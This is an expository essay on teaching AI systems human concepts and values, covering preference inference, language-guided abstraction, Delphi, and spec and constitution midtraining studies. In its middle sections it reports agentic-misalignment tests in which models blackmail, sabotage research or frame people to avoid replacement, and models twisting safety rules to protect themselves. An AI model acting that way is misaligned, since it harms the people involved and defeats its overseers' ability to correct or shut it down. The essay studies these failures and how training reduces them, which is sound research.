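The state of a room can provide some of the missing information about what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been living and working in a place before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place reflects what they care about. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

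The method considers every path that a resident could have taken to leave the room as it is, and looks for the reward that makes the observed condition most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, θ is a candidate set of preferences, and the sum runs over all past paths τ that end in s₀. Suppose the resident's shortest route passes through the vase, and that someone indifferent to vases would have broken it 80% of the time. Someone who cares would almost always leave it intact, so the odds that the resident cares become about five times higher when the robot finds it whole. The robot then adds the inferred preferences to its written reward.

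Shah and colleagues compared this with two methods that penalise side effects in general. One penalises any change to the room, and the other penalises actions that put some conditions of the room out of reach:

| Situation | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
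| Fragile toy train that moves | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, as the task says | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, which the task omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the resident's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

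The penalty for any change led the robot to break the train at once, since a broken train stays where it is. The method based on preferences treated breaking the train as bad but its position as unimportant. This method failed with the distant vase because the resident had no reason to go near it. The vase would have survived whether or not the resident cared about it, so its condition didn't show what the resident wanted. When the robot didn't know where the resident had started, it considered more paths the resident might have taken, including some that would have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

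These tests gave the robot a new task in a familiar room, which is a mild kind of distribution shift. The researchers designed each small grid world to show a particular property of the method, and they supplied the world's rules and features, including a count of broken vases. The robot could not have extended its caution to a glass bowl unless someone had supplied a feature that covered both vases and bowls. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for hand-written features by training networks to encode the robot's observations and work backwards from them. In simulated robots, the method reproduced a particular skill from a single snapshot of an expert performing it.

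The condition of a room also does not reveal preferences that nobody had to act on. People want the air to contain oxygen, as Shah and colleagues note, but they did nothing to put it there, so the method would miss that preference.

### Using language to choose what matters

A language model can supply the broad categories that these methods lack, such as "fruit" or "electronics". Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use one to decide which parts of a scene a robot should take into account. A person demonstrates a task and describes it in a few words, and the method then works in four steps:

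1. Software turns the camera image into a list of the objects in view and their properties.
2. GPT-4 decides which of them matter to the described task.
3. An image editor produces a mask in which the relevant objects are white and everything else is black.
4. The robot learns to imitate the demonstrations from the masks alone.

A robot that sees only the mask can't rely on the colour of the table. This is like marking the grass as irrelevant in a photograph of a cow, except that the language model does the marking and can repeat it in scenes no person has looked at.

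The main tests used a simulated robot arm, with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Robots with masks needed fewer demonstrations than those trained on the full image. Peng and colleagues then changed the scenes by recolouring the relevant objects or adding a distracting one. After 50 demonstrations, the robots with masks did better in the changed scenes than a robot trained on the full image, even though that robot's demonstrations included random noise to make it more robust. The design almost guarantees this result for colour, because a pink heart and a red one have the same white silhouette if GPT-4 includes pink hearts under "heart".

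The method also helped with new instructions. Robots trained on scenes with one fruit at a time, and on requests for a tomato or an apple, could respond better to "Bring me a fruit" when both were present. After a single demonstration of throwing away a soda can, a real four-legged robot could throw away a water bottle with other objects around. Most of its failures came from software that found an object but described it badly.

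The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for every object, so the main tests measured the choice of features without the difficulty of perceiving them. In a separate comparison, 18 people chose the relevant features either from scratch or by correcting GPT-4's list. Correcting the list took significantly less time, and robots trained on GPT-4's uncorrected choices performed about as well as those trained on the corrected ones. Most of the common sense therefore came from the language model's training text, and the person added a sentence and some demonstrations.

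A short description also leaves out preferences that the speaker takes for granted. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, infer these from changes in behaviour. Suppose a person carrying a can to the bin walks straight over a shirt on the floor but goes round a drill. The instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the difference. The method gives GPT-4 the two scenes and the instruction, tells it that the behaviour differed, and prompts it for preferences that could explain why, with a probability for each. If one preference stands out, such as avoiding electronics, the robot adds it to the description before choosing features. If none does, the robot asks the person.

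On the real robot, this led to the right behaviour with objects that had not appeared in the demonstrations. The robot avoided a laptop and walked over a pair of trousers. In simulation, the training examples showed only part of each preference. For someone who wanted ripe tomatoes, for instance, they included red tomatoes but not dark red ones. The method tended to outperform the version that ignored preferences, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four of nine scenarios, with five test scenes in each. The researchers had chosen widely shared preferences, which a language model is likely to guess. For personal preferences, such as a favourite food, GPT-4's guesses were less certain, and robots that asked the person did better than robots that relied on the best guess.

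### Learned moral judgements

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations in an attempt to teach it the moral side of common sense. The judgements came from four existing collections, all made by crowdworkers, covering social norms, moral judgements, short stories and unjust social biases. Delphi only judged actions described to it, but an agent that could make such judgements reliably could check a plan for problems that its instructions didn't cover.

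Delphi took some context into account. It judged "ignoring a phone call from my boss" to be bad, and still bad "during workdays", but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting", according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. But it had trouble with actions that might be illegal. Its developers gave the example of running a red light because you're in a hurry, which should never be acceptable. An emergency might excuse it, so a model still has to consider the circumstances.

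The 90 per cent in Discover's headline was a poor predictor of Delphi's answers once the public could ask it anything. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon got it to make racist and sexist statements and even to approve of genocide. It accepted spending $15, $15,000 and $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and objected only at $15 billion. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards made visitors accept terms and conditions before asking a question. Visitors were looking for failures, so their examples don't show how often Delphi went wrong, but they do show that a system can agree with crowdworkers on most cases and still give absurd answers to others.

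The project continued, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. By then people were using general-purpose language models as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of these models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios, which may not measure the moral reasoning it needs in practice.

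## Explaining the reasons behind the examples

The companies that build general-purpose language models can't collect a judgement for every situation either. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a long description of how their models should behave, called a model spec or a constitution. They then use alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model on demonstrations of that behaviour, usually conversations where an assistant responds well.

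Demonstrations have the same weakness as photographs of cows on grass. A model that turns down harmful requests in conversation may have learned to avoid harm, or only to turn down certain kinds of request. Both rules fit the conversations, but they can lead to different behaviour when the model works as an agent, reading and answering a company's email, and nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Tests for "agentic misalignment" gave models in this role information that they might be replaced and a chance to prevent it by acting unethically. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail.

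In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

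One response is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour, in the hope that it can use them to decide what to do when no rule or example applies. Others argue that values are too vague to constrain a model in new situations, so developers should write more detailed rules.

### Documents first, demonstrations second

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Synthetic document training continues this process with text that another model has written for the purpose. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, insert it between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning:

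1. The developers write a spec that describes the behaviour they want and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents about the spec. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, these include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
3. The model in training learns to predict the text of these documents.
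4. Alignment fine-tuning then trains it on conversations that follow the spec.

Anthropic uses a similar method with Claude's constitution. To vary the documents, Kutasov and colleagues have Claude list about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrites every draft with access to the constitution. Some documents are meant to be neutral or critical, as real writing about the constitution would be.

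Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a question and an answer and trained separate models on these, which remembered less and made up more. The researchers suspect that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

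### Same examples, different values

Li and colleagues first tested their method on preferences about cheese. They wrote two specs that called for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other to a liking for things associated with American culture. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

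The two copies developed different preferences on other subjects. The one trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Neither the conversations nor the documents had covered these choices, so the models were extending a value beyond its examples.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could work:

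P(value | examples) ∝ P(examples | value) × P(value)

The two values predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the examples can't favour either. If documents have made affordability eight times as plausible as patriotism beforehand, it is still eight times as plausible after any number of cheese conversations. Still, models generalised better when they were trained on the cheese conversations as well as the documents and general instructions. Presumably, once a model's behaviour matched the documents in one respect, it was more likely to match them in others.

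The Decoder reports that including both the value and the behaviour in the training data wasn't enough, and that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. This is good evidence that the explanation itself has an effect, at least in a small model with a harmless preference. It also means that the method can teach a bad reason as readily as a good one.

### From conversations to agents

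Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The demonstrations were conversations with one question and one answer, while the tests involved long email records, tools, and an opportunity for harm that the model had to discover for itself.

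They compared the method with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. In its first stage, a model learns from responses that include written reasoning based on the developer's policies. Li and colleagues imitated that stage but not the reinforcement learning that follows it in the full method. The table shows how often two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, took a harmful action:

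| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the treatments | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, written reasoning without the documents accounted for 40 of the 47 points of improvement. Documents followed by conversations with no written reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. This could help developers who prefer not to train a model's reasoning directly because they may want to monitor it for signs of trouble.

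The tests were unfamiliar in form, but they measured what a model would do to preserve itself, a subject the spec covered. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a principle from conversation when it acts, but not that principles about one kind of harm prevent another. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one kind of misalignment and did not test the method against stronger pressure from reinforcement learning.

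The advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning data a developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios don't count the documents. With the most data and written reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment fell close to zero with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to separate the two methods. This comparison also used only one training run per setting.

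The order of training may matter too. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that a model should learn about its spec before it has any idea of itself. Otherwise it might take the documents as a description of what its developers want it to display. The researchers replied that they normally train on the documents first, but they started the agentic tests with models that were already working assistants to find out whether the method could improve models in actual use.

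### Rules, more rules, or reasons

Developers disagree about how much a spec should explain. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a mixture of background values and "explicit, legible rules", while Claude's constitution relies more on explained values and judgement. Li and colleagues point out that people have argued about these choices mostly on philosophical grounds, and they ran an experiment instead.

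Three specs were built around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the rules alone.

The clearest difference was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. A model might argue, for example, that its own deletion is an irreversible action of the kind a rule tells it to prevent. The table shows how often this happened:

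| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule against irreversible actions leaves unclear whom it is meant to protect. Giving the reason for the rule can clear this up, and so can subrules if their author foresees the misreading. The spec with reasons and the spec with subrules matched in length, so the advantage of reasons here can't come from having more text. Reasons also had to be specific. According to The Decoder, concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

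These results support writing reasons into a spec, but they don't show that reasons can replace rules, because every spec in the experiment contained the five rules. Li and colleagues also tested all the specs on the same family of scenarios.

### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues worked with much stronger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment tests, so neither could have learned about them from its training text. They mainly measured how often the models misbehaved, averaged over three situations in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

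The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of cases in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved properly. Training on these responses reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then produced the responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined to do wrong, but it discussed its ethics and values more often. This time misconduct fell to about 3%. The reasoning was in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

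They got at least as good a result from conversations that looked much less like the tests. In this "difficult advice" dataset, a user has a reasonable aim that they could achieve by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the assistant advises them. In one example, a power-grid engineer wants automatic defences to act without waiting for human approval. The assistant discusses why the approval rule exists and suggests ways to speed up decisions, but lets the people responsible choose a limit.

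| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Proper conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset used about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of test-like cases. Its results are also better evidence of generalisation, because the model was trained to advise other people and then behaved better when it was placed in tempting situations itself.

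Performance outside these tests matters more, since a model can learn to pass a test without improving in general. To measure this, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of both models trained on test-like cases. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like cases. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on those cases. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison by Kutasov and colleagues is stronger evidence.

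### Documents and stories about Claude

Because the advice dataset worked, Kutasov and colleagues went on to teach the constitution more broadly. They trained models on documents about it and on stories in which an AI behaves well, then on ordinary conversations. With a large set that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI character's thoughts. Adding about 12,000 stories that modelled good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

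The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less, although a model could learn to recite it without being influenced by it. Models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had learned from constitution documents, and trained all four further. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth. However, the extra training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

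### What changed along with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. Their results fit this conclusion, but the responses behind the drop from 15% to 3% differed in more than whether they gave reasons. The original responses already gave some reasons. In one, an assistant for a boat-repair business declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The new instruction produced more ethical reasoning, but also more openness and more deference to people, and any of these might have helped.

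The ablations, which each left out one step of the procedure, support the same conclusion. To make the advice dataset, Claude wrote a question, improved it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the step that improved the question, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Yet the unrevised answers were also advice about dilemmas, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and such advice would normally include reasons. Giving some explanation was therefore not enough, and the difference came from the quality of the answers or how closely they followed the constitution.

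A more direct test would keep the assistant's conduct and style the same and change only the reasons, for instance by attaching each explanation to the wrong case. Stacey and colleagues did something like this when they shuffled the words their model was supposed to attend to. In this research, Li and colleagues came closest when they compared documents that attribute behaviour to a value with documents that don't, but they used simpler behaviour and weaker models.

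Variety alone also helps. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the conversations used in reinforcement learning, without changing what the user asked. The tools were never useful for the task, and nothing explained why harmful behaviour was wrong, but scores on the misconduct tests still improved somewhat faster than without the additions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for much more variety, including examples of decisions such as whether to escape human control. The essay compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the network has seen only forks with three to five tines, it may fail on one with two, and the obvious remedy is to include more kinds of fork. The essay also warns that training a model to state a goal that conflicts with the rest of its training might fail once the model can reason well enough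 to notice the conflict.

People wrote very little of the text in these experiments, only the constitution or spec and the instructions for generating data. Models wrote the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers in the advice dataset, and training on them improved the same model. It could evidently reason well about these dilemmas when given the constitution, so the training probably taught it few new moral concepts. The training made the model apply what it already knew even without being given the constitution, much as a simple adapter helped some vision models use information they already had better.

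### Results from other laboratories

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 documents in which AIs face a choice and act well. The documents explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The researchers trained a second copy on documents in which AIs act badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

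On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst. On most of the chat tests, those two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without such documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. Average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly among the three copies.

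This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who also found documents alone far less effective than documents followed by demonstrations. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that stories about well-behaved AIs helped Claude without any demonstrations aimed at the problem. The results may differ because of the documents, the underlying models, or the later training, which covered mathematics and programming for OpenAI's model and harmlessness for Anthropic's. OpenAI also suggests that such documents may make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

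Another small study suggests that later training can erase the effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion towards animals. The model scored 77% on a test of this compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on instructions and responses. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports results on four kinds of test that differed from the training conversations, including one in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to endorse delusions. Fine-tuning on conversations improved behaviour in all four. Training on documents improved it in most, and often added to the benefit of the conversations. An earlier Google DeepMind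 post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, likewise attributed most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, and little to reinforcement learning.

The team did not compare training with and without reasons, so this confirms that the procedure can work, but not why. The procedure was also hard to get right. The researchers spent many weeks without positive results from documents, and early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Some versions also lost general abilities. Some of this damage could be mistaken for success, since a model might stop misusing its tools only because it had forgotten how to use them.

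Examples that are each sensible can also teach the wrong rule when combined. Google DeepMind trained a model on conversations in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests, to encourage it to check what users meant. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?", because the conversations included too few cases where the assistant should simply answer. The most successful description of the model's intended traits also explained when to set them aside and how to weigh them against each other.

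OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the values behind its rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge situations their instructions don't address. The revised document groups its guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its aim as applying human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human intent. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't fully follow the new version and is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles.

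The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) thinks the new spec is still mainly a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. His main criticism is that many of the spec's examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. If honesty, kindness and caution all favor the same reply, a model that follows any one of them will match the example. Explaining why the reply is right could help, but only if the explanation also settles which value should prevail when they conflict.

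## The rival view that scale supplies human concepts

Many of the methods described so far take their concepts from a large model that nobody taught concept by concept. For example, GPT-4 picked out the objects that mattered to a robot's task, and CLIP scored how well pictures matched concepts that people named. If ordinary training on enough varied data produces human concepts, developers could focus on collecting data and skip the concept labels and corrections.

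### One efficient way to organise data

The theoretical argument starts from Sotala's suggestion in 2015 that there may be one best way to organise a given body of data for a given task. Jacob Cannell, replying online, thought this followed from the idea of an optimal solution in computer science. He argued that once the data, the goal and the limits on computation are fixed, there is only one best solution, apart from different ways of encoding it. No real system finds that solution, but the closer two systems get to it, the less they can differ. His example was that the part of the brain that first processes images and the first stage of most layered vision networks both learn Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle.

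Cannell's argument is too strong, because very different solutions can be equally or almost equally good, as with the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained. More varied data and more tasks rule out more solutions, so the argument applies best to large general-purpose models.

Sotala answered that people and machines would share concepts only under two further assumptions, that the same organisation suits both brain cells and digital computers and that the brain has evolved something close to it. He thought the first unlikely to be literally true. He found the second plausible for old skills such as combining sight and touch, which people do almost optimally, but not for recent ones such as abstract mathematics. Cannell replied that the cortex seems to learn everything from vision to physics by the same general method, so it wouldn't need time to evolve a separate one for mathematics.

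### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, bases a similar idea on physics. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information useful for predicting other things. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be false:

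- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information relevant to distant things.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of learner come to use approximately the same summaries.

We can expect such summaries because noise destroys most details over a distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a yes-or-no detail passes along a chain of objects and has a 10% chance of reversing at each step. Its correlation with the original is 0.8ⁿ after n steps, or about 0.11 after ten steps and 0.01 after twenty. A quantity that passes along without loss keeps a correlation of 1. Chan, Lang and Jenner prove a general version of this in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). Information about the start of a chain can't increase from one step to the next or fall below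 zero, so it settles at some limit. Any information that survives over a long distance must therefore pass along almost perfectly, and distant observers of every kind can learn only from that information.

Chan and colleagues also point out that learners could use the same information and still form different concepts. A gear has a speed ω and a temperature T, but aω + bT also summarizes it, for any numbers a and b. The hypothesis implies that most learners will represent speed and temperature separately rather than as an arbitrary blend. A vision model's concept of a cow could be such a blend, mostly animal and partly grass.

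According to Chan and colleagues, the evidence from neural networks is mixed. The chess program AlphaZero developed concepts that human players use, and separately trained image networks often contain similar features. But other features appear in only one network, and different training runs of BERT generalise differently. Networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order.

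Chan and colleagues also complained that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis, although Wentworth considers it mainly an empirical claim. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists more recent theoretical work, including attempts to define summaries that stay the same when a learner describes the world differently. It also lists the Platonic representation hypothesis, which researchers have tested much more.

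### Measuring whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and models trained on either could learn to represent the same underlying world.

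Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. This tendency can also produce shortcuts, so it favours human concepts only when the data are varied enough that shortcuts cause errors.

To measure convergence, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They then listed the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's own caption. The score for that picture is

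score = (number of items on both lists) / 10

and the overall score is the average. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, and the highest scores reached about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this represents strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations.

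Their study of colour gives more direct evidence about human concepts. Models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and an arrangement computed from how often colours appear together in photographs looks roughly the same.

Huh and colleagues also work out what one family of models should converge on. These models learn which things occur together, and at their optimum the similarity of a and b is, up to a constant,

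log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. If pictures and words both recorded everything about an event, models trained on either would learn the same similarities.

However, even a perfect model of these statistics would not solve the problem of cows and camels. Of the 1,000 photographs, half show cows, half show grass and 47.5% show both, so the formula gives log(0.475/0.25) = 0.64 for "cow" and "grass" and log(0.025/0.25) = −2.30 for "cow" and "sand". The model would correctly associate cows with grass, and the link would weaken only if the data included more cows away from grass. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to reflect the social bias in their data more accurately but not to remove it.

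### Later tests of convergence

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Some measures give higher scores to models that represent each input with more numbers, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and found the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded that threshold.

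They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure that compares the overall layout of two representations, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. With more capable language models, the two representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how far apart the items were.

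Even the agreement on neighbours was coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. The agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Given a car to match, both models may pick the same neighbour from a small collection because it contains only one other car. With more cars to choose from, the vision model can pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

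Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the lists of neighbours grew to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Newer language models with better scores on reasoning tests did not agree more with vision models, although the original trend partly continued on simpler language tests.

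Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows mathematically that the drop in larger collections is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region when there are more pictures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement about relationships extends to the overall structure after all, but weakens when distances must match more closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

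Agreement between models is also weak evidence that either has a human concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures cannot distinguish a representation of one thing from a representation of whatever usually accompanies it. Two models that both recognised cows by the grass around them would agree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data develop similar representations, but rejects the claim that these representations are converging on reality.

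### Why CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures

CLIP's performance is evidence for this view. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and it handled several kinds of distribution shift much better than earlier models. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lose about 6.

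A model that is more accurate on familiar pictures is usually more accurate on changed ones too, so researchers use a measure that allows for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed pictures − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet score

If ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the changed pictures, a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the changed pictures has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

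In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether CLIP's captions explain this advantage. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with category labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the part of CLIP that processes language raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

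Another experiment used 14.8 million captioned photographs from a more varied Flickr collection. Fang and colleagues compared a CLIP model with one that first learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained the latter to classify the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category:

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on changed pictures |
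|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with pictures and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then category names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the wording of CLIP's prompts and its method of learning by matching pairs as causes. Earlier studies had shown that removing training pictures at random lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. That left the particular pictures CLIP had learned from as the cause. Captions helped indirectly by letting developers use a wide variety of pictures without labelling them consistently.

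This is good evidence that better data can improve performance on unfamiliar inputs without special teaching of concepts. But Fang and colleagues compared whole collections rather than changing only their variety, so another difference between them could be responsible. Their tests included sketches and objects against unusual backgrounds, but did not systematically reverse a misleading cue. Zaazou and Thomas found that even the newer SigLIP 2 did far worse on its worst group than on average when tested on images of birds with swapped backgrounds.

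### Different tasks, different concepts

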